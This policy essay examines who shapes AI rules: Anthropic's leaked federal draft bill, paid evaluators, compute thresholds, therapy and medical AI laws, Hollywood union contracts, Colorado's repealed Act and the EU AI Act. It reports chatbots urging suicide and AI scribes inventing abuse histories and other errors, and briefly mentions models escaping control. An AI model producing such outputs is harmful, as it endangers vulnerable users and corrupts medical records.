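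Amodei defended the court route on different grounds in December. He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion need not follow a rigorous procedure and may end up approving things too easily. In his view, an agency that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be stricter, so a rule that sounds lenient may be strict in practice. He added that Anthropic has learned how such rules work from releasing models, and asked critics not to dismiss that experience as self-interest.

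The history of chemical regulation is evidence against his view. The EPA had to justify its asbestos ban in court, which struck down most of it, and the agency gave up on such bans for 25 years. The FDA must also give reasons that a court can review, but a drug stays off the market until the agency is satisfied. Who has to act first and who bears the burden of proof probably matter most. Anthropic's draft requires the government to act first and to prove its case, as the 1976 chemicals law did.

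The word "imminent" makes this even harder. The draft required an evaluation every 180 days, and a report to Commerce within 72 hours if the evaluator found an imminent danger. A risk that emerged the day after an evaluation could go unexamined for almost six months unless an incident revealed it. A 45-day halt might come too late if the department had to wait until it could prove that the harm was imminent.

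Still, Anthropic had asked for something that developers were expected to resist. By Amodei's account, it was the first large AI company to support any legal power to block a release, and nobody had pressed it to do so. The fourth prediction was that coalitions of AI adopters neglect risks whose remedy is to stop a product. That prediction is wrong about Anthropic's request but more accurate about the wording.

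### Evaluators whom developers pay

The draft relied on outside evaluators to identify dangers, and let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition prevents a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator with a flat fee still wants the developer's repeat business. If it charges $2 million per evaluation, losing a developer that orders about two a year would reduce its annual revenue by about $4 million. Credit rating agencies face the same kind of pressure from bond issuers.

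Anthropic's draft had no standards or licensing for evaluators, and Bullock predicted, in a comment that Hashim quotes, that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act includes both. Licensing could counter some of the pressure to be lenient, since an evaluator that could lose its licence has a reason to be strict. Mowshowitz noted that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. A lenient evaluator would therefore also weaken the power to halt models, because the Commerce Department would have little other evidence to show a court.

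Anthropic's public position had been stronger. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that the draft was supposed to turn into law, Anthropic called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough funding and access. According to Hashim, the draft never allowed the Commerce Department to set such standards or to define what counts as a safe model.

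Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in three ways. It had good provisions on developers' own security, dealt with failures to contain a model, and addressed the risks of AI that automates AI research. All three concern what happens inside companies like Anthropic, so a developer that only wanted to regulate others would have left them out.

### Preemption and the account of December 2026

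Like the sponsors of the 2016 chemical reform, Anthropic offered new federal duties in exchange for limits on state law. In June it had said that state rules should remain in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal (Quartz, 2026). The draft went further than the FRONTIER Act by protecting developers from state orders to suspend a model. Because it gave no agency the power to raise standards, only another act of Congress could have replaced the lost state laws.

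Anthropic's explanations changed over the following weeks. Its spokesperson first said the bill represented the company's framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later Cimino promised to revise the section on preemption to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

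In December Amodei went further and took responsibility. He said that the preemption was too broad and that his staff should not have packaged the text as if it were a complete bill. He said he had not read it because it was a quick response to requests from congressional offices, not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047. He still maintained that Anthropic had always lobbied for exactly what it published.

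That last claim is hard to reconcile with the text, at least on the evaluators' standards. Haste may explain much of the draft, including the empty findings and the missing penalties. It is a less convincing explanation for a clause that stops state courts from suspending a model, because someone had to think of that and write it down. The fact that Amodei had not read the draft also matters less if lobbying works as free staff work, because a busy office can use the text it receives, whatever the chief executive would have thought of it.

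Amodei takes a stricter position in his November essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with AI regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, strongly agreed both with letting states go further and with keeping companies open to lawsuits. The position on lawsuits is evidence against one of the self-interested motives discussed earlier, because a company that wanted regulation for the legal protection would be unlikely to give up that protection in advance.

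By then, Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the November election, and they will take control in January 2027. Hashim had already written in October that stronger state laws were imminent. Anthropic may have changed its position because of the criticism, because of the election or because it was persuaded, and we can't tell which from its statements. The next bill it supports or tries to amend will be better evidence.

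### Where the threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from

Most American laws on advanced AI define an advanced model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with fewer operations doesn't trigger the duties that come with each new advanced model, however capable it is, so a high threshold benefits developers.

The number's history suggests that the industry did not choose it for this reason. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a possible cut-off. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at universities and research institutes. That October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on models above the same figure. Outside estimates put GPT-4, among the largest models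 of the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was roughly five times that figure and was aimed at future models.

The order treated the number as a stopgap until the Commerce Department chose something better. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a lasting definition was in place. By then SB 1047 had borrowed the figure, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act later used it too. Developers' employees helped propose the threshold, but academics did too, so the number alone is weak evidence that the industry shaped these laws.

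The better criticism is that legislators wrote into law a fixed number that will go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. It would fall below California's threshold almost at once, and below a threshold ten times lower in the third year, while remaining just as dangerous. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

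Anthropic's leaked draft used the lower figure of 10²⁵, which the EU's AI Act also uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The draft would therefore have covered models that SB 53 leaves out. Whatever its other faults, the draft did not use the threshold to exempt Anthropic.

A lower threshold may also cover smaller developers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The draft partly addresses that concern by applying some duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

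The Carnegie Endowment (2025) questions whether laws should regulate individual models at all. Companies now combine several models with other software and improve their results by using more computing power when the models run, so the number of operations used in training is less and less useful for judging what a system can do. A rule that covered whole companies above a certain size or level of research spending would still apply if one model became cheaper to train.

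### Rules for work inside a developer

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) names five principles for a federal law. Two of them, risk assessments and mandatory testing with audits, are familiar. The other three are evaluators with the same access as employees, the power to hold back the most advanced models for safety reasons, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI.

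Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with such embedded evaluators. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal pact of 2026, advocates similar steps for the whole industry. Such access could reveal dangers that a periodic audit would miss. But the SEC's staff also had close access to Bear Stearns under a voluntary programme and could not make it raise capital.

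The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. In a hypothetical case where building each model takes 30 days, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations in a year from about 12 to 8. If AI shortened the work to 7 days, the wait would reduce it from 52 to 17. No developer could produce more than 26 generations a year, however fast it worked. The limit therefore affects a developer whose AI does most of the research much more than it affects a slow developer.

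That makes the request unusual, because Anthropic would be among the first companies the limit slowed down. But a legal limit would also stop competitors from overtaking Anthropic while it waited, so Anthropic would have reasons of both self-interest and safety to support a rule that binds everyone. The voluntary version is harder to explain by self-interest, although the delay is only two weeks and Anthropic can drop it at any time.

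The effect of the waiting period would depend largely on how a statute defined the use of a model to build its successor. Anthropic's engineers already write most of their code with Claude. If the waiting period applied only to research AI carried out without human direction, a developer could avoid it by keeping one engineer nominally in charge.

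## What rules have other users of AI obtained?

Some deployers of AI also fall outside the rules because they keep a human nominally in charge. In California, for example, a clinic does not have to tell patients that AI wrote a message if a clinician read it before it was sent. Professions, unions and governments have all obtained rules on AI that do not restrict some of their own uses, and legislators have sometimes exempted users who did not ask for the rule.

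| Rule | Who asked for it | Whom it restricts | What it spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Social workers' association | Therapy chatbots and, more lightly, therapists | Therapists' AI notes and paperwork; physicians |
| California SB 1120 (2024) | Doctors' association | Health insurers | Doctors' own AI |
| California AB 3030 (2024) | A legislator | Clinics and hospitals that send AI-written messages | Messages that a clinician has reviewed |
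| Hollywood agreements (2023 and 2026) | Writers' and actors' unions | Studios | Writers' own use, with the studio's consent; AI training, after notice |
| Colorado AI Act (2024, since repealed) | State legislators | Developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions | Banks, insurers and health providers that met certain conditions |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The Commission, the Parliament and national governments | Developers and deployers in most fields | Military and national security uses; some police uses |

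### Therapists in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first states to ban therapy by AI. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers initiated the bill, and nobody in either chamber voted against it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* requires that a licensed professional conduct any therapy offered to the public, and it allows the state to fine a company up to $10,000 per violation.

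The Act limits therapists too. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. They may use it for scheduling, billing, notes and the analysis of anonymised data. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

These permitted uses are close to what therapists already do. KPBS (2025) reports that 56% of psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey used AI tools in their practices, up from 29% a year earlier. Most used them for emails, homework assignments, reports or notes. NASW-IL (2025) plainly tells its members that they can still use AI for billing, scheduling and notes.

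Under this clause, a therapist needs a client's written consent only if AI works from a recorded or transcribed session. A therapist who summarises the session from memory and has a chatbot turn the summary into a note does not need consent, although the ordinary duty of confidentiality still applies.

The text also changed in ways that favoured other professions. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), the official bill history, a House committee removed behaviour analysts and physicians from the definition of a licensed professional in March 2025. The limits on detecting emotions and on therapeutic conversation apply only to licensed professionals, so psychiatrists, who are physicians, are not bound by them. Read literally, the same definition would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which was almost certainly not the aim. The Illinois Medical Society supported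 the bill, and NASW-IL thanked the society afterwards. The doctors may have asked to be left out, but the bill history gives no reason for the change.

The committee also dropped a consent requirement for administrative work. Clients lost little from this, because billing and scheduling rarely require a recording of the session.

IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from the state's professional regulator, describes the law as protecting patients while "also protecting the jobs" of thousands of providers. The law bans software that competes with therapists and permits software that helps them, as Stigler's theory would predict.

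But there is a good reason to treat the two differently. A therapist reads the note and can lose a licence over it, and the Act makes the therapist fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. A chatbot's reply goes to a person in distress without anyone reading it first. NASW-IL cites one chatbot that told a user to commit suicide and another that approved of taking methamphetamine before driving a cab.

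This defence depends on therapists noticing mistakes in their notes, and those mistakes can be serious. ClearHealthCosts (2025) found that AI notetakers had added suicidal thoughts and sexual abuse that clients had never mentioned. One therapist reported a note that recorded childhood sexual abuse and a medical condition, neither of which the client had experienced. The therapist caught that error, as the law expects, but journalists cannot hear about errors that nobody has caught.

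AI notes may also be associated with changes in care. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* describes a study of notes from 20,302 adults' annual check-ups. AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the record, wrote 5,076 of the notes. These recorded more psychiatric symptoms on average, but the doctors who used them were less likely to diagnose or treat depression. The study was not an experiment, so the difference may arise because doctors who choose scribes practise differently. The study also covered primary-care doctors, who would not be subject to the Illinois limits.

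Oregon's nurses obtained a narrower law. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* reports that the Oregon Nurses Association supported a ban on AI using the title "nurse" or its abbreviations. The ban protects patients from a real deception without limiting nurses' own use of AI, because the software they use at work does not need the title. But it regulates only what a product is called, so a hospital could still have a program do part of a nurse's job under another name, even if the program did it badly.

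### Doctors and insurers in California

California's SB 1120 limits how health insurers use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may assist, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse or reduce care as medically unnecessary. The California Medical Association (CMA), which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill, meaning it brought the proposal to a legislator and campaigned for it. *Health care coverage*, by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes the bill's aim as physician oversight of insurers' decisions.

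The California Medical Association did not object to AI in general. Its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) calls AI "an important and increasingly utilized tool in diagnosing and treating patients". The law does not restrict that use. Anna Yap, an emergency physician who testified for the association at a hearing, defended treating doctors' AI differently from insurers'. The Mountain View Voice reports that she said the FDA evaluates the AI models doctors use to develop treatments, whereas insurers' tools do not face the same scrutiny.

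Her argument holds for software such as programs that look for tumours in scans, which the FDA regulates as medical devices. It is much weaker for software that writes, because a 2016 federal law took most administrative and record-keeping software out of the definition of a medical device. AI scribes and programs that draft messages therefore generally reach clinics without FDA review.

A better defence is that insurers and doctors have different incentives. An insurer saves money each time its software wrongly refuses a treatment, and the patient may be too ill to appeal, whereas a doctor gains nothing from a false entry in a patient's notes. But this defence does not cover every medical use, because a clinic that charges for each procedure could profit from software that recommends too many.

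A more direct comparison is a later bill that would have barred AI from replacing the judgement of licensed professionals in medical settings, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee proposed instead requiring medical facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision-support software, which is close to what SB 1120 requires of insurers. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and physicians' associations were among its opponents.

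Doctors therefore sought human oversight of insurers' AI, while some of their associations resisted a similar rule for doctors' own workplaces. The associations may have objected to other parts of the bill, which also covered chatbots and the privacy of health data. The nurses also had an interest of their own, since the bill would have stopped employers from using AI to let unlicensed staff do licensed work.

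### Messages that a clinician has read

AB 3030 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a human. The law firm Duane Morris notes that neither duty applies if a human provider has read and reviewed the message before it goes out. The law sets no penalties of its own and relies on the ordinary disciplinary process, which the state's medical board handles for doctors.

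The record does not show that doctors obtained this exemption. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described AB 3030 as the idea of its author, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, and listed no supporters or opponents. By August 2024, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) listed one supporter, the campaign group Oakland Privacy, and no opponents. The California Hospital Association was neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker*. The CMA sponsored SB 1120, but neither analysis of AB 3030 lists it as a supporter or opponent. It may have spoken to legislators privately, but the fact that the exemption suits doctors is not evidence that it did.

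The exemption sensibly gives clinics a reason to have someone check each message. But a patient who receives an AI-written message can't tell whether the clinician rewrote it or only glanced at it before sending it. The law could have required a short notice that AI wrote the message and a clinician reviewed it.

Such a notice would probably do little harm to patients' trust. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,455 members of patient advisory committees, who preferred the AI replies to the human ones whether or not they knew who had written them. Telling them that AI was involved lowered their satisfaction slightly, and they liked the shortest notice best.

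### How well do clinicians catch AI's mistakes?

The Illinois law and AB 3030 both rely on a professional to correct what AI writes, and AI scribes make many errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 British and American consultations, some of them scripted, and obtained 565 notes. Repeated searches found 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to examine further. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained.

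By that method, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Errors were most common in allergies and medication, and some notes invented details of the patient's identity. After telephone consultations, scribes recorded what patients had said as findings from a physical examination. The exact rate deserves little weight, because Fox and colleagues show that the share of faulty notes ranges from 28% to 97% depending on the standard used. Even 28% is high for a medical record, though these notes are drafts that a clinician has yet to sign.

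The research review *For the record*, which covers voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes by 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%. If clinicians did equally well with AI scribes, the share of notes with an error would fall from 31.3% to about 4%. A clinic that writes 50,000 notes a year would still file roughly 1,900 with errors.

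That estimate may be optimistic. Dictation software's errors are mostly misheard words, which look odd on the page, whereas an AI scribe writes fluent sentences that may be false. According to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader must remember what was left out.

Doctors seem to check a draft less carefully when it reads well. At NYU Langone Health in New York, a team tested AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who read the results found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes.

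*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows why such trust is hard to avoid. In its experiment, 46 physicians made 736 decisions with access to an AI system that looked up and cited medical sources. The system raised their accuracy by 11.8 percentage points. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice 64.3% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, some gave up correct answers, and they were more likely to do so if they thought its citations supported its answer. Physicians using the AI were no more accurate than the AI alone.

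Doctors who used the system made fewer mistakes overall, which is good for their patients. The result is less encouraging for a law that relies on doctors to catch the system's errors, because a citation can persuade a doctor to drop a right answer as well as a wrong one.

Messages to patients are a somewhat different case, because doctors reject most of the drafts that software writes for them. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, including several pilots in working clinics. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot and 20% in another. In a third, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

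The AI drafts that doctors do use can still influence them. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Harvard Medical School's page on the experiment, *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, reports that the replies doctors wrote on their own differed in content from both the AI drafts and the replies they wrote with AI's help. Doctors who began with a draft tended to keep its substance. The AI misjudged the urgency of a problem more often than it got medical facts wrong, and a doctor can easily miss that kind of error in a polite and well-informed letter.

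Careful review also takes up time that the software is supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the message. In one of the pilots in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. A clinic that buys the software to see more patients therefore has a reason to hope for quick reviews.

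British family doctors who use AI scribes vary widely in how much of the software's writing they correct. In a survey of 141 users, *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 44% noticed errors in 10–30% of documents. About 41% corrected nearly everything the software wrote, but 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. Half of the users thought the errors were minor or insignificant. They may be right, but they could judge only the errors they noticed.

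Existing professional duties therefore protect patients, probably better than a notice that patients learn to ignore. But neither state requires anyone to measure how well those duties work. A regulator could check this cheaply by comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the sessions, and fixing any problem it found would also help patients whose notes were not in the sample.

### Hollywood's writers and actors

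The Writers Guild of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won their AI rules in 2023 through long strikes. The rules are part of contracts, so they bind only the studios that signed them and protect only the work the unions represent.

Under the writers' agreement of 2023, AI output does not count as a writer's work. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft must disclose that AI produced it and can't pay the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios can't require writers to use AI, but writers may choose to use it if the studio consents.

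Polygon reports that the agreement also set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms. Although this doesn't require studios to make any shows, it probably protects jobs more directly than any of the AI clauses, because a studio can't replace half the room with software, however capable the software is.

The successor agreement, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps these protections and adds a clause on training. According to the WGA, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but the new clause gives it no veto. A studio that trained a model for itself on scripts it already owned might not have to give notice, since it would not be licensing them to anyone.

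The Guild's most pressing concern in 2026 was its health fund. The Guild's summary says there were fewer jobs because the industry had contracted, but does not attribute this to AI. The deal brings the fund at least $321 million over four years and contains no promise about how many writers the studios will employ. Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026).

Actors have a different problem, because studios can copy their faces and voices. Their 2023 agreement required consent and payment for digital replicas. The 2026 agreement adds rules on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters not copied from a particular actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". A producer who wants a synthetic performer must show that it would add "significant additional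 value", and the union may bargain over its use.

The contract does not define that value, and both phrases are open to dispute. A film with 36 human actors and four synthetic ones might well meet the promise to use actors "overwhelmingly", since 90% of its cast would be human. If a producer counted lower costs as added value, the second test would exclude almost nothing. An arbitrator may have to settle what the words mean, and until then the actors' right to bargain is more useful to them than the standard.

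The unions have a sound defence of the gaps in these agreements. A union bargains for its members and has no authority to negotiate for translators or visual-effects artists outside it. A writer's use of AI does little harm to anyone else, since the worst likely result is a poor script. Requiring the studio's consent also limits that use, because a studio needs clear copyright in what it buys.

The defence is weaker for training and replicas. If a studio licenses scripts to an AI company, the resulting system may compete with writers who never belonged to the Guild and will receive nothing from the licence. A famous actor can profit from a replica that does two jobs at once, while the supporting actor who might have had the second job gets no say. Still, the studios wanted freedom to train AI and the unions wanted limits, so the modest training clause mostly reflects the unions' limited bargaining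 power, not a privilege that writers obtained for themselves.

### Colorado's repealed AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It covered systems that helped decide who got a job, a loan, insurance, housing or medical care. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of traits such as race or disability. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' effects.

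Banks, insurers and health providers all use AI for such decisions, and the Act treated each of them separately:

- A bank complied automatically if its regulator examined it under rules on AI that were substantially equivalent to the Act. Those rules had to require, at a minimum, regular audits for discrimination and steps to reduce it.
- An insurer complied automatically if it was subject to a 2021 Colorado law on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms.
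- A health provider covered by federal privacy law was exempt when AI only made a recommendation, a human provider had to act on it, and the recommendation was not high-risk.

The usual defence of all three exemptions is that someone else already supervises these businesses, so a second set of rules would add cost without adding protection. This defence holds up well for banks, at least on paper, because a bank whose regulator had no equivalent rules would have had to follow the Act.

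The insurers' exemption was looser. It referred to a serious law on the same problem, but when legislators passed the Act, the state had written detailed rules under that law only for life insurers. Other insurers would have been exempt because of rules that did not yet exist.

The exemption for health providers again relied on human review, which is a doubtful safeguard given the evidence on doctors' reliance on AI advice. But the exemption was narrow, covering only recommendations that were not high-risk. A hospital that used AI to decide which patients got scarce treatment would probably have remained under the Act.

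None of this shows that banks or insurers wrote the exemptions. Legislators often leave a regulated business to its existing regulator, partly to avoid contradictory orders. No one can say how the exempted uses would have fared, because the Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged it in court. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the Act while its replacement was pending.

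Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the Colorado AI Act with "reservations", signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the replacement followed several years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and those worried about the burden on companies. Many in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites pressure from the Trump administration, which wanted to preempt state AI laws.

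Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision about a consumer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says it mainly covers transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The law no longer requires impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says it also removes the duty to prevent discrimination. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it.

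Suppose a lender's software refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Under the 2024 Act, the lender would have had to look for that difference and take reasonable care to prevent it. Under the new law, a refused applicant has rights concerning her own application, but she can't learn the two rates from one refusal. Civil-rights law still forbids the discrimination, but somebody has to find it before the law can be enforced.

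Companies that wanted less regulation gained more when the whole Act was reopened and repealed than any industry had gained from its own exemption in 2024. To qualify for its exemption, a bank had to show that it was under equivalent supervision. The new law relieves deployers in general of the duty that the exemption had lifted for banks.

### Governments and the EU AI Act

The national governments that helped pass the European Union's AI Act of 2024 in the Council also run armies, intelligence services and police forces that use AI.

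The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a private contractor. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems, and member governments added national security in 2022. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, examined records of closed Council meetings and reported in 2025 that France had led the push for the exclusion, with support from several other governments.

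The Act covers police but allows them exceptions. It bans live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The European Parliament had voted for a complete ban in June 2023, but governments insisted on the exceptions in the final negotiations that December. The Act also bans software that reads emotions in workplaces and schools, but police may use it in interviews under conditions, because it counts as high-risk there rather than prohibited. Illinois, by contrast, forbids even licensed therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions.

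Even accurate software is likely to make mistakes when police scan a crowd. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people at a festival, five of whom are wanted, and the system recognises all five. If it also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 innocent people, it produces about 100 false matches. Only five of the roughly 105 people it flags, or about 5%, are wanted. Officers have to work out which matches are false, and if they get one wrong, they may search or arrest an innocent person.

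The police exceptions come with several safeguards. A member state must pass its own law before its police may use live facial recognition. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The police must also assess the effect on people's rights beforehand. These checks are stronger than most of the professional duties that other AI adopters rely on, because the person who decides does not work for the user. But they share a weakness with those duties. The police register such systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so outsiders will find it hard to learn how often the matches are wrong.

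Governments justify the national security exclusion mainly by arguing that the Union had no power to regulate national security, which the EU's founding treaties leave to each member state. This argument has some merit, but it does not explain why the exclusion is so broad. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government imposing duties on private companies cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The Union could probably have regulated at least some of the companies that sell AI to intelligence services.

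Governments also cite secrecy as a defence, but it justifies less than they claim. An intelligence service can't publish what its software looks for without helping the people it is looking for. But it could let a cleared inspector test the software in private. Parliamentary committees and special courts in several member states already examine other secret work. They may ask about AI, but the Act does not require them to test it. The word "exclusively" limits the damage somewhat, because a system that a security service shares with the police must meet the Act's requirements for the police work.

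The governments were lenient toward companies too. Goodwin notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementation of the Act. Companies that benefit will still have to comply when the delay ends, whereas the exclusion for national security has no end date.

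## Which AI risks do these coalitions leave out?

Risks that a law never mentions are harder to notice than explicit exclusions, such as the one for national security in the EU's AI Act. Researchers have begun to look for unmentioned risks by comparing AI laws and policies with long lists of risks.

### Counting the risks that AI laws mention

The most detailed count covers the US federal government. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, executive orders and bills that Congress had not passed. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study used a list of 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, a database at MIT.

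An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document's coverage of each risk. The possible scores were no mention, a brief mention and "good coverage", which usually meant at least a paragraph on specific safeguards. The table gives the results for 12 of the risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
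| Unreliable systems | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort, such as creative work | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |
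| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

Jobs, the environment and the concentration of power all rank near the bottom, which fits the prediction about people outside a coalition. But the documents mention AI that pursues its own goals no more often than they mention environmental harm, even though a model escaping control was one of the three dangers in Anthropic's draft bill. If developers like Anthropic had set the federal agenda, that risk should have ranked much higher.

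These counts measure how much attention a risk gets, and that attention may bring little protection. One document in AGORA describes a National Weather Service research fellowship and lists AI as a possible topic, yet it counts as much as a major executive order. AGORA also leaves out most general laws, such as pollution or employment laws that bind AI companies along with everyone else.

The scores are rough, too. The project chose Claude after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn that AI models' scores of policy texts vary with the prompt and the model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an older version of the results, notes that the model had misunderstood the term "governance failure",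 so the table omits it, although Claude found it in 267 documents. Errors like these could easily reorder the bottom rows, but they are unlikely to explain why nearly half of the documents mention security weaknesses and only about one in 20 mentions inequality or worse jobs.

A larger collection has much the same gaps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents, most of them American. The Initiative lists AI welfare, interactions between agents, devalued human effort, concentrated power and environmental harm as the risks with the least coverage. Both counts draw on the same archive, so their agreement adds little evidence.

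Hung and colleagues also used a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each of 24 risks. The median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the risks, but only 20% of the documents that mentioned fraud and manipulation also mentioned that sector. Banks and insurers use AI themselves, so the low figure could mean that adopters are escaping rules on their own conduct. Existing law explains it at least as well, because finance already has its own regulators and AGORA omits most of their general rules.

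Government fits the prediction poorly. Of the 392 documents that mention public administration, 269 describe specific controls or duties for it, the highest share for any sector. Some of those duties don't restrict anyone, such as an Act that sets up AI training for federal purchasing staff. Still, a government can give orders to its own agencies more easily than it can pass a law on private companies, and the US government seems to have given such orders often.

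None of these counts records who asked for a document or drafted it, so none can show that a coalition caused a gap. Policies that developers wrote for themselves allow a more direct comparison. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score across all 21 was 1.04 for keeping AI under control and 0.30 for economic risks. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and 0.3, and Google DeepMind's scored 2.3 and 0.0. The gap between the two kinds of risk is thus about three times as wide in the developers' own policies as in the overall averages.

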